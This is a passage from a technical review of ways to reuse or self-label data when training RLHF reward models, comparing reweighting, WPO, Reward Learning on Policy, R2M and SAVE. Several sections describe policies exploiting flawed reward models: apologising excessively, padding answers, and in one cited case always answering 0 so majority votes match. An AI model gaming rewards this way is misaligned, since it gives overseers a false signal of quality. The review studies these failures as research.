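| Pythia 1B | 62.9% → 73.6% | 62.2% → 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% → 75.4% | 68.5% → 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | Not tested | 54.1% → 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% → 89.6% | 82.5% → 82.0% |

For both Pythia models, moving the reference while keeping the reward model fixed did at least as well as the full method. The newer experiments also tuned the strength of the KL penalty for these models, which probably helped. But for Qwen 1.5B, the moving reference gave no benefit in 2026, while the full method had gained 9.1 points in 2025. This is the best evidence that retraining adds something, although it comes from single runs with different algorithms and cannot separate the effect of reweighting from that of retraining without it.

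Moving the reference does more than weaken the penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum against the same reward model, three stages with a penalty of $\beta$ should produce the same policy as one stage with $\beta/3$. But when the researchers tried a range of weaker penalties with Pythia 1B in the 2026 experiments, none did as well as moving the reference.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues think the explanation is how training proceeds within each stage. The score climbs quickly and then levels off, and with further training the policy tends to settle where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. They argue that a reward model is more often right in such places, since a high score that collapses after a slight change probably comes from a mistake in the reward model.

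In their measurements, the fixed reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses late in each stage. A reward model's accuracy can therefore recover without new labels or retraining if the policy moves to responses that the model scores more accurately. However, their proof assumes continuous actions rather than text, and they warn that a policy could also settle on responses whose scores are stable but wrong.

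The moving reference worked less well on the chatbot task. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty, it raised Qwen's win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% at 0.5 billion parameters but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% at 1.5 billion and from 52.8% to 49.2% at 3 billion. Both papers found large gains on summaries and small or inconsistent ones in the chatbot experiments.

Moving the reference is the easier first step for a developer, because it needs neither the old policy's probabilities nor a new reward model. The next step would be to retrain the reward model with equal weights. Reweighting is worth adding only if it works better than equal weights.

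### Weighted Preference Optimization

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) earlier applied a similar idea to DPO, multiplying the loss on each comparison by the current policy's probabilities for the two responses. To keep long responses from getting vanishingly small weights, it uses each response's geometric mean probability per token. If this mean is 0.5 for both responses, the comparison has a weight of 0.25, whether the responses are 20 tokens long or 200.

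A policy is less confident on some prompts than others, so even its own typical responses to those prompts can get low weights. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point.

Weighted Preference Optimization leaves the old policy's probabilities out of its weights. Suppose the current policy is equally likely to give two responses, but one was ten times as common in the old data. Weighted Preference Optimization gives each copy the same weight, so the common response still has ten times the total influence. An importance weight would cancel the difference. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the simpler weights are correct only if the old policy gave all responses the same probability. But researchers can calculate these weights for data from any source, including models whose probabilities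 are unknown.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on about 63,000 comparisons of other models' responses, with five seeds for each setting. They measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers. Weighting the comparisons raised the win rate of a Mistral model from 20.6% to 24.4% and that of a Llama 3 model from 28.2% to 33.8%. Without the correction for confidence, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%.

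Most of the benefit came from the rejected responses. Weighting comparisons only by how likely the policy was to give the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. This makes sense if rejected responses mainly help by discouraging things the policy actually does. But the weights don't change the DPO objective for each pair. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech* (2026) notes, DPO can succeed by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further.

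Ackermann and colleagues ran the method without the correction for confidence and found less benefit. They describe it as a consistent improvement on DPO, but in their main results it beat DPO in only three of six settings. It raised Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries from 43.7% to 47.0% and lowered Qwen's on the chatbot task from 67.6% to 64.5%.

Zhou and colleagues concede that reweighting does not replace samples from the current policy. They built comparisons from five responses by the starting policy and one by GPT-4 Turbo, and used GPT-4 Turbo to label them. Plain DPO on these comparisons raised the Mistral model's win rate to 37.9%, 17.3 points above DPO on the old data, while reweighting added 3.8 points.

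## Training the reward model on samples it labels itself

Reweighting works only with responses that people have already judged, whereas self-labelling uses new responses from the current policy. Labels taken directly from the reward model's scores would only repeat what the model already predicts, so researchers have looked for additional information to combine with the scores.

Reward Learning on Policy, published in 2024, checks ten responses to the same prompt for agreement. R2M, from January 2026, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states. SAVE, from May 2026, compares each response's score with the policy's expected score on that prompt.

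### Agreement among ten responses

Lang and colleagues begin with an ordinary round of RLHF, which gives them a reward model and a trained policy. Their method then continues as follows:

1. The policy writes ten responses to each unlabelled prompt.
2. A smaller language model, DeBERTa, checks whether responses imply one another. Two responses that imply each other in both directions go into the same group, because they mean roughly the same thing.
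3. If the largest group holds fewer than half of the responses, the method skips the prompt.
4. Otherwise, the response in the largest group with the highest score from the old reward model becomes the preferred one. A random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model on the human comparisons and the self-labelled ones together, then train a new policy from the supervised model.

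Suppose six of ten answers recommend descaling a kettle with vinegar, three recommend citric acid and one recommends bleach. More than half recommend vinegar, so the best-scoring vinegar answer becomes the preferred response. The rejected response is three times as likely to be a citric acid answer as the bleach answer, although citric acid works well. The method's assumption comes from reasoning problems, where a model's most common answer is more likely to be correct, but household advice can have several good answers.

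Lang and colleagues checked the labels against those of a simulated annotator. They also tried simpler ways of making labels and measured how often the resulting policies beat an older OpenAI model.

| How the method made its labels | Labels that matched the annotator | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy judged a pair | 52% | 46.0% |
| The old reward model ranked a pair | 56% | 48.9% |
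| Largest group, for all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, if it held at least half | 59% | 50.2% |

Grouping was no better than the old reward model's ranking until the researchers skipped prompts without enough agreement. Those prompts may be harder to label. A fairer test would have used the old reward model to rank pairs from the accepted prompts only, since it may also be more accurate on those prompts.

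By the formula used earlier, a label that is right 59% of the time carries 0.023 bits of information, compared with 0.010 bits at 56%. If all errors were independent, about five of the 59% self-labels would carry as much information as one label from a person who is right 70% of the time. But the errors are not independent if the policy usually makes the same mistake, because the largest group will then contain that mistake.

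In the version that began with human labels, human judges preferred the new policy's answers to the older model's in 57.4% of cases, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With 805 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Lang and colleagues took the PPO figure from an earlier paper, so the judges and training runs may also have differed. With simulated judges, the gain was slightly larger, from 46.8% to 50.2%. Two smaller benchmarks showed gains of 3 and 5 points, but they have only 100 and 80 prompts, and the 805 prompts already include a version of the second.

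### Longer answers and skipped prompts

The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. The selection rule may explain part of this difference. If the old reward model gives longer responses higher scores, choosing the highest-scoring response from the largest group will favour long responses, while choosing the rejected response at random will not. Training on these pairs could then strengthen the preference for length that caused the problem in the kettle example.

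One of the paper's examples suggests that this happened. When asked which drawers to have for clothes, the PPO policy listed seven. The policy trained with self-labels listed ten, including one for cleaning supplies, such as an ironing board, and one for first-aid and sewing kits. Lang and colleagues present this answer as more comprehensive, but some readers would consider it padded.

The agreement rule also rejects many open-ended prompts. The policy gave ten responses with ten different meanings when asked to describe the life and reign of King Charles II. For prompts about a good fruit for a fruit salad and a short biography of a scientist, no more than two responses to each prompt shared a meaning. The method accepted requests for synonyms of "tenacious", the main idea of a passage and an explanation of why the sky is blue.

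Long answers are probably also judged equivalent less often. If one biography mentions a prize that another leaves out, neither DeBERTa nor a careful reader should treat them as equivalent, even if both are excellent. The self-labelled data therefore come mostly from prompts with a fairly definite answer. The reward model learns little about how the policy has changed on open-ended prompts, where style matters most.

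### A variant without self-labels

Lang and colleagues also tried using the policy's responses without deciding which was better. The reward model still learns from the human comparisons, but it has a second training goal that uses two of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the reward model's internal representations of these responses, each expressed as a probability distribution. The additional loss is

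$$L_M = -I(z_1;z_2) + D(z_1,z_2),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much one representation reveals about the other, and $D$ is the KL divergence averaged over both directions. Minimising this loss keeps what the two responses have in common and removes what differs. The researchers multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the ordinary loss on human comparisons.

The additional loss is meant to make the reward model ignore superficial differences between the new policy's responses. However, a reward model must distinguish between two responses to the same prompt, so the loss may also make it ignore differences in quality. In the experiments, training with this loss did slightly worse than self-labelling, with a win rate of 49.1% from simulated judges and 56.5% from human judges. A different representation loss, which kept as much information as possible about each response, lowered the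 simulated win rate to 44.4%, below that of PPO.

### A less successful repetition

In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues compared their reweighting method with the self-labelling method, which they reimplemented from the paper because they could not find a public implementation. They used a larger DeBERTa model and accepted prompts whose largest group held at least four of the ten responses, because both changes helped slightly. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a gold model.

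| Task and policy | PPO | Reward Learning on Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

Self-labelling did worse than PPO in three of the four settings. In the first row, which averages three runs, it was also much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points compared with 2.7 for PPO. The other rows come from single runs.

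The comparison slightly favours PPO, which trained on 300,000 samples for the summaries, compared with 200,000 for the self-labelling method. Ackermann and colleagues also drew new responses to the prompts in their existing comparisons, whereas Lang and colleagues used a separate set of prompts. Even so, the method gained 2 or 3 points in the original study and lost 5 to 8 points in most of the later tests, so there is little reason to rely on it.

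### Using the policy's internal states

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, argue that the policy's hidden states can help a reward model detect when the policy is exploiting it. They describe a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. Reinforcement learning then made the policy apologise more and more, and training collapsed.

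To see whether hidden states reflect this kind of failure, the researchers sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. The policy's hidden states had an average similarity of 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. This difference could help separate the two kinds of response, but the researchers needed human judgement to decide which kind was which.

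Their method, R2M, works in five steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, eight in the chatbot experiments, and the system saves the hidden states from its last layer.
2. The reward model reads each response and summarises it as a vector. An added attention module uses this vector to extract relevant information from the policy's hidden states, producing a second vector.
3. A final layer turns a weighted average of the two vectors into a score. The original vector has all the weight at first, but its weight falls to 0.6 or 0.7 during training.
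4. After the policy has learned from these scores, the system scores the responses again using the policy's latest hidden states. It labels the highest-scoring response to each prompt as better than the lowest-scoring one.
5. The system trains the attention module and the final layer on these labels, leaving the rest of the reward model unchanged.

The training loss combines the usual loss on the labelled pair with a second term:

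$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{pair}} + 0.3\,H, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

To calculate $H$, the system standardises the scores for a prompt to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then converts them into positive shares $p_j$ that add up to 1, with larger shares for higher scores. $H$ is the entropy of these shares, which is highest when they are equal.

Huang and colleagues added this term because responses become more alike late in training and receive nearly identical scores. They say it widens the gaps between scores. But standardising the scores removes the overall size of the gaps, so making every gap ten times larger leaves $H$ unchanged. The term can only change the relative spacing of the scores, and it is lowest when one response scores far above the rest.

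The labels in step 4 still come from the reward model's own ranking. If the most apologetic response scores highest, it becomes the preferred response again. R2M can correct this error only if the hidden states change the ranking first, and the attention module has no outside judgement to guide that change.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument. If $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error, it derives the limits

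$$\epsilon_{\text{R2M}} \le \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,C + L\Delta, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{ordinary}} \le C + L\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures distribution shift, $C$ and $L$ are constants, and $\gamma$ measures how closely the combined representation matches an ideal one. The first limit on the error's size is lower whenever $\gamma$ is above zero, but the actual error need not be smaller. The distribution-shift term, $L\Delta$, is the same in both limits, so the argument does not show that R2M reduces the damage from distribution shift itself.

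### R2M's results

The experimental results are stronger than the theory. R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points over training with a fixed reward model, across two policy models and two similar reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from about 75% to 81% or slightly more. The chatbot answers became shorter, with average length falling from 2,216 to 2,011 for a Llama 3 model trained with GRPO, so padding does not explain the gain.

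R2M training made the reward model more accurate on 1,024 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by a language model. Adding the untrained attention module first lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with the other, and training then raised it to 77.4% and 78.6%. The test used stored pairs, so it did not measure how accurately the reward model ranked the current policy's own responses.

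Removing parts of the method from the Llama 3 runs with RLOO gives some idea of what mattered:

| Version | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M without the self-labelled pairs | 31.5% |
| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

The noise result suggests that the hidden states contain useful information. But about half of the gain remained when the researchers trained with the entropy term alone, so the self-labelled pairs were not essential.

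*The Flip Side of RLHF*, the paper that introduced SAVE, reports smaller gains from R2M in another test. With the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy and GRPO, R2M added 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with the 3.1 points Huang and colleagues found. With a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy, it added only 0.3 points. The two papers used different reward models, so their results are not directly comparable.

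### Comparing a score with the expected score

R2M always treats the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one, even if both are equally good. SAVE tries to avoid this by checking whether each response scores above or below the policy's usual level on that prompt.

To make this possible, the researchers add a value head to the reward model as a second output. It takes only the prompt as input and predicts the average score of the policy's responses. Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the value head learns to predict their mean score. The rest of the reward model stays fixed during this stage.

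Each later training step uses 32 prompts, with 16 new responses to each. Let $r(y)$ be a response's score, $v$ the value head's prediction and $a = r(y) - v$. A filter removes responses with scores too close to the prediction, keeping only those for which $\sigma(|a|)$ is at least a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.75 and falls steadily to 0.5 by halfway through training. At first, a score must therefore differ from the prediction by at least 1.10. A quarter of the way through training, 0.51 is enough, and from the halfway point the filter keeps everything.

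The remaining responses form a set $P$ with scores at or above the prediction and a set $N$ with scores below it. If either set is empty, the prompt contributes nothing to the reward model's training. Otherwise, the reward model minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_+ = \log\Big(e^v + \sum_{y\in P}e^{r(y)}\Big) - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{y\in P} r(y),$$

$$L_- = \log\Big(e^v + \sum_{y\in N}e^{r(y)}\Big) - v.$$

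$L_+$ pushes the scores of the responses in $P$, as a group, above the prediction, while $L_-$ pushes the scores of those in $N$ further below it. The prediction stays fixed during this update. The value head is then trained to predict the new mean score of all 16 responses, including those that the filter removed. Its learning rate is 100 times higher than the reward model's, so it can adapt to changes in the policy while the reward model changes slowly.

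Finally, the updated reward model rescores the same responses, and the policy learns from the new scores. PEBBLE, a 2021 method for control tasks, reused data in a similar way. According to *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), PEBBLE stores an agent's past behaviour and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from it. Rescoring does not improve the reward model, though, which learned from comparisons labelled by a scripted teacher.

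### One SAVE update with four scores

Suppose the policy gives four answers to the kettle question at the start of training, and the value head predicts an average score of 2.0. The table shows what happens if training can adjust each score separately and changes it by exactly the slope of the loss. A real update changes parameters that affect every score, and by much smaller amounts.

| Answer | Score | Difference from 2.0 | Treatment | Change | New score |
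|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | +2.0 | In $P$ | −0.13 | 3.87 |
| B | 3.2 | +1.2 | In $P$ | +0.22 | 3.42 |
| C | 2.3 | +0.3 | Filtered out | 0 | 2.30 |
| D | 0.5 | −1.5 | In $N$ | −0.18 | 0.32 |

The losses before the update are

$$L_+ = \log(e^{2}+e^{4}+e^{3.2}) - 3.6 = 0.86,$$

$$L_- = \log(e^{2}+e^{0.5}) - 2 = 0.20.$$

Answer D moves further below the prediction, as intended. B rises, but A falls slightly despite having the highest score, because $L_+$ also pulls the answers in $P$ towards one another. The value head then moves from 2.0 towards the new average, 2.48.

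The update helps if A and B are sound and D recommends bleach. B's lead over D grows from 2.7 points to 3.1, so the reward model predicts that 96% of people will prefer B to D, up from 94%.

But suppose the initial ranking is wrong. A and B are padded to 300 words, and D is the complete 120-word answer that most people would choose. The scores are the same, so the update is the same. D loses 0.18 points, and the reward model assigns a higher probability to people preferring B to D. If the policy is then trained on these scores, the training favors padded answers even more strongly.

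The result is different when both answers are in $P$. If A is padded and B is better, A's lead shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.45, and the predicted preference for A drops from 69% to 61%. This weakens the mistaken preference, but the lead would shrink just as much if A were better, so SAVE also weakens correct preferences between good answers.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* proves that training the policy for higher scores also produces useful training data for the reward model. The proof assumes that the reward model's self-labelling loss rises as the policy moves towards responses on which the reward model makes larger errors. In the example, the combined loss is 1.06 whether the ranking is right or wrong. The assumption might still hold on average across many prompts, but the loss does not guarantee it.

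### A puzzle about the expected score

In one example from the paper, SAVE avoids a bad label. Two answers to a question about the topic of a passage, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", mean the same thing but score 7.47 and 7.72. Training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers would teach the reward model that the second is better. Both scores are above the value head's prediction of 5.38 for this prompt, so SAVE does not treat either answer as better than the other.

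This works only because the prediction is wrong. If 7.47 and 7.72 are the lowest and highest scores for the prompt, the average lies between them, more than two points above the prediction. If the prediction were accurate, the two scores would fall on opposite sides of it. The filter would then remove the two answers in the first half of training, but in the second half the update would push their scores apart.

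One experiment also supports this. When the researchers replaced the value head's prediction with the actual mean score of the 16 responses, the reward model became much worse. They conclude that SAVE needs a learned prediction, but the value head is itself trained to predict that mean. The reward model may have become worse because the actual mean always has scores on both sides unless all the scores are equal, so even a prompt with 16 equally good responses can produce labels. A less accurate prediction sometimes falls above or below all the scores, in which case SAVE skips the prompt.

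### What SAVE improved

The researchers trained their reward models on responses from two policies and tested the models on six benchmarks. The starting reward model had 3 billion parameters and came from the Skywork project described earlier.

| Reward model | Average accuracy, Qwen 2.5 3B policy | Average accuracy, Qwen 3 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on stored comparisons | 76.4% | 76.4% |
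| Highest score against lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAVE with the actual mean | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE with an unchanging policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE without the changing filter | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Full SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The 1.3-point gain with the Qwen 3 policy shrinks to 0.9 points when compared with more training on stored data. Letting the policy change during training added 0.8 points with this policy and 0.3 with the other, which is weak evidence that newer samples help. About two thirds of the 0.8-point gain comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. Replacing GRPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm also lowered the average to 76.8% or 76.5%, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

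PPE Preference, which tests reward models on people's choices between chatbot answers, is the benchmark closest to the purpose of RLHF. With SAVE, accuracy on it rose from 68.4% to 68.6% with the Qwen 3 policy and fell to 67.5% with the Qwen 2.5 policy. The gain was larger on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and detect subtle errors. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 80.0% to 82.3% with the Qwen 3 policy.

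Better reward models led to somewhat better policies. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests with a language model as judge, the Qwen 3 policy had a win rate of 31.9% before any reinforcement learning. GRPO with the original reward model lowered this to 30.2%, while training alongside SAVE raised it to 33.5%. A fresh policy trained with the final reward model from SAVE reached 33.9%, which is 3.7 points above ordinary GRPO but only 2.0 points above the starting policy.

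On AlpacaEval 2, the fresh policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for ordinary GRPO and 50.0% before training. With the smaller Qwen model, the fresh policy also did better than the one trained alongside SAVE. These results fit Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting the policy helps. They also mean a developer can use SAVE to improve a reward model and then discard the policy that supplied the samples.

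### How much the additional information helps

All three papers also tested a version that relied on the reward model's own ranking, without the agreement rule, the hidden states or the expected score.

| Paper and measure | Original reward model | Own ranking as labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues: simulated win rate | 46.8% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| Huang and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 with GRPO | 29.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
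| Huang and colleagues: summaries with GRPO | 75.2% | 67.0% | 81.0% |
| *The Flip Side of RLHF*: reward model accuracy, Qwen 3 policy | 76.0% | 76.1% | 77.3% |

Ranking alone gave small gains on two chatbot tests, no real gain in accuracy and a large loss on summaries. The full method, R2M, did better on all of these, and the difference was largest on summaries, at 14 points. R2M also trains an attention module that the ranking-only version lacks, which may explain part of the difference.

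It is not obvious why ranking alone should help, since the labels contain no information from outside the reward model. Retraining may change which mistakes the reward model makes, as it may have done in the reweighting experiments. In Lang and colleagues' case, the original figure also comes from a different paper.

### Computing costs

On four A100 GPUs, SAVE took 29 hours, compared with 26 for ordinary GRPO, and peak memory rose from 50 to 62 gigabytes. The increase is modest because reinforcement learning generates the responses anyway. With the Qwen 2.5 policy, SAVE's accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.4% when the number of responses per prompt was cut from 16 to four.

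Huang and colleagues also measured R2M's memory use and running time, and describe the increase in both as negligible. The policy already computes its hidden states, and R2M trains only a small part of the reward model. If the policy and reward model run on different machines, sending the hidden states between them could add substantial overhead for long responses. The researchers suggest placing a copy of the attention module beside the policy, so that the machines send only one short vector per response in each direction.

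Reward Learning on Policy needs much more computation because it trains both the reward model and the policy a second time. Most of the extra computation goes into retraining the policy. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, PPO took about 12 times as long as training the reward model. Comparing ten responses with one another in both directions can also take up to 90 checks per prompt, or 1.8 million for 20,000 prompts.

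All of this costs little compared with human labelling. SAVE takes three additional hours on four GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $24, the same as 24 human labels at $1 each.

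## What reuse cannot tell us about human preferences

A self-labelling method can use as many of the policy's responses as the developer can afford to generate. But quantity cannot make up for one thing these responses lack:

1. An unlabelled sample shows what the policy writes, not what people think of it.
2. Two accounts of human preference can fit all the old labels equally well and still disagree about the policy's new responses.
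3. The policy learned from the old labels, so it would write the same new responses whichever account is true.
4. The new responses therefore give no reason to favour either account.

Bayes' rule puts this more exactly. If $A$ and $B$ are the two accounts, $D$ the old labels and $U$ the unlabelled samples, the odds between the accounts are

$$\frac{P(A\mid D,U)}{P(B\mid D,U)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(U\mid A,D)}{P(U\mid B,D)}.$$

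If two accounts of human preferences fit the old labels equally well, the likelihood ratio for those labels is 1. If the policy would produce the same responses whichever account is true, the likelihood ratio for the responses is also 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however many more responses are sampled.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), comparisons can determine all the scores, apart from a constant added to each, if they show how often people would choose each side of every possible pair. But old comparisons cover only the kinds of pairs that the old policy produced.

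### Two groups of readers

Suppose the people asking household questions fall into two groups. For thorough readers, every extra 40 words adds one point of value, however long the answer is. For brisk readers, the same is true up to 120 words, but every extra 40 words after that subtracts a point.

| Comparison | Thorough readers who prefer the longer answer | Brisk readers who prefer the longer answer |
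|---|---|---|
| 40 words or 80 words | 73% | 73% |
| 120 words or 300 words | 99% | 1% |

All the old comparisons are between answers of 20 to 80 words, and at those lengths thorough readers and other readers make the same choices. We could not tell from even a million such labels how many readers are thorough. The reward model learns to add a point for every 40 words, and the policy learns to write 300-word answers.

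If 20% of readers are thorough, 21% of all readers will prefer the 300-word answer to the 120-word one, and if 80% are thorough, 79% will. The policy writes the same 300-word answer in both cases, so the developer could generate 200,000 of these answers without learning which case is true.

Ten labels, which would cost $10 to $100 at $1 to $10 each, would almost settle which case is true. Suppose the developer considers the two cases equally likely and asks ten random readers to choose between the shorter and longer answers. If eight choose the shorter one, the odds are over 3,000 to 1 that only 20% of readers are thorough.

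Those labels still would not show which readers want which kind of answer. If the groups are the same size, the votes split evenly and the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, just as it would if no reader cared about length. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that binary choices alone cannot identify a mixture of reward functions. They add that current methods treat disagreement between annotators as noise, so the reward model follows the majority. To serve both groups, the developer would have to record who gave each label or ask readers what they want.

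### What a pretrained model already knows

Even without new preference data, one answer about what people prefer may be more likely than another. A language model's pretraining text contains a lot about what people like, including many complaints about padded writing, so a reward model built from that language model may extrapolate sensibly from old labels.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They trained reward models without any human labels. Their algorithm gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It gives each example the label to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability, given the other labeled examples. It also repairs contradictions, such as A beating B while B beats A. It keeps a change that makes the whole set more predictable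 and consistent, and sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

On a dataset of chatbot answers, this beat training on human labels from one annotator per pair, measured against the majority vote of four people. Wen and colleagues then used a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on mathematics and coding. Another reward model scored the assistants, so the result does not show directly what users would think.

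The researchers also built a task that the method could not solve. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". The model had learned a good deal about poetry from its training text but nothing about this person, so it did no better than chance when asked simply which poem was better.

A model's prior knowledge can replace labels when a preference is widespread and people have written about it, but it helps less with the tastes of a particular group. Larger models may not fix this. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million examples from public forums. The larger models were better at spotting deceptive answers and at questions with definite answers, but there was no such trend on subjective preferences. The subjective tests used a limited number of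 judges, some of them AI systems, so the judges' quirks may have hidden some improvement.

In the two-group example, a pretrained model may correctly predict that not everyone wants a 300-word answer about a kettle, but it can't determine what share of this product's users prefer short answers.

### When agreement is evidence

The argument assumes that the policy would write the same responses whichever account is true. This is often false for factual questions. A policy with some skill at arithmetic will answer 42 more often if a sum comes to 42 than if it comes to 41, so its samples carry information about the correct answer.

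*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared how two rewards changed a policy on mathematics problems. One rewarded each response that matched the most common answer among 16, and the other used an answer key. On all five models, the two rewards changed the policy in the same direction on average, within the margin of error.

The majority answer was often wrong, but the wrong labels mostly cancelled out. Each update combines many prompts, and a prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's response to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, yet the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

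Errors cancel only if they differ from prompt to prompt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of prompts with wrong labels and $B$ the number of prompts in a batch. Let $\rho_g$ measure how far the correct updates for different prompts point the same way, and $\rho_e$ how far the errors do. If the errors are as large as the correct updates, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct part is

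$$M=\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}}.$$

With 30% wrong labels and $\rho_g = 0.02$, this gives:

| Prompts per batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors with a common direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts nearly eliminates the effect of unrelated errors but hardly reduces the effect of shared ones. In the experiments, randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that selected the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones changed it.

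A reward model that overrates padding makes the same mistake on every prompt. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model gave a measurably worse direction than the majority vote. Their result supports using agreement in place of an answer key in mathematics, but it also explains why many self-labels will not average out a bias towards length.

Agreement among sampled answers can mislead even on factual questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, rewarding the majority answer eventually makes the policy give its most likely answer every time, whether or not it is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting often lowered small models' accuracy on hard science problems, and that neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its words showed which problems to vote on.

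Longer reasoning may make agreement between sampled answers less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

A policy can also learn to make its answers match regardless of whether they are correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model trained on majority votes learned to answer 0 to science questions, regardless of the question. Both published responses contained the right answer in their working but ended with 0, and they received full reward because all the model's responses matched.

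Agreement between answers is therefore useful when a question has one right answer, the policy's errors vary between prompts and someone checks that the answers have not collapsed. If ten answers all recommend vinegar for descaling a kettle, that may be good evidence that vinegar works, but if all ten are 300 words long, that is no evidence that readers want answers of that length.

### When old labels contain the answer

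Reweighting helps when the old labels favour one account of human preferences but the reward model is too simple to reflect everything in those labels.

Suppose that 20% of readers are thorough, and that ten of 1,000 old comparisons pair a 120-word answer with a 300-word one. The other 990 are between short answers. The reward model can only learn a straight line, with a fixed number of points per word. The line that best fits the short comparisons rises, while the one that best fits the ten long comparisons falls. If all comparisons have equal weight, the learned line rises and the model favours padding. If the current policy writes only long answers, importance weighting gives the ten comparisons enough weight to make the line fall.

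The reweighted model is worse on short answers but better on the answers the policy now produces. Ackermann and colleagues have this benefit in mind when they assume that the reward model cannot represent the true human reward. The information still comes from ten human labels, and without them no weights could produce the falling line.

### Exposing an error and correcting it

SAVE, which trains the reward model on how each response scores against the policy's expected score, comes with a theory of why the policy's samples should be useful. *The Flip Side of RLHF* writes the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error, and uses $S$ for the average squared error on the policy's current responses. Its main lemma rests on three conditions:

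- Training the policy for higher scores increases $S$.
- When $S$ increases, the reward model's self-labelling loss rises by at least some fixed multiple of the increase.
- The KL penalty grows by less than that rise in the loss.

Policy training therefore makes the reward model's task harder, in the sense that its loss rises by more than the penalty. The proof takes only a few lines because the conditions already assume nearly all of the result. The condition on $S$ describes overoptimisation, and is plausible once the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. The link between $S$ and the loss is harder to accept because the loss can be the same whether a ranking is right or wrong, as the earlier example with four scores showed.

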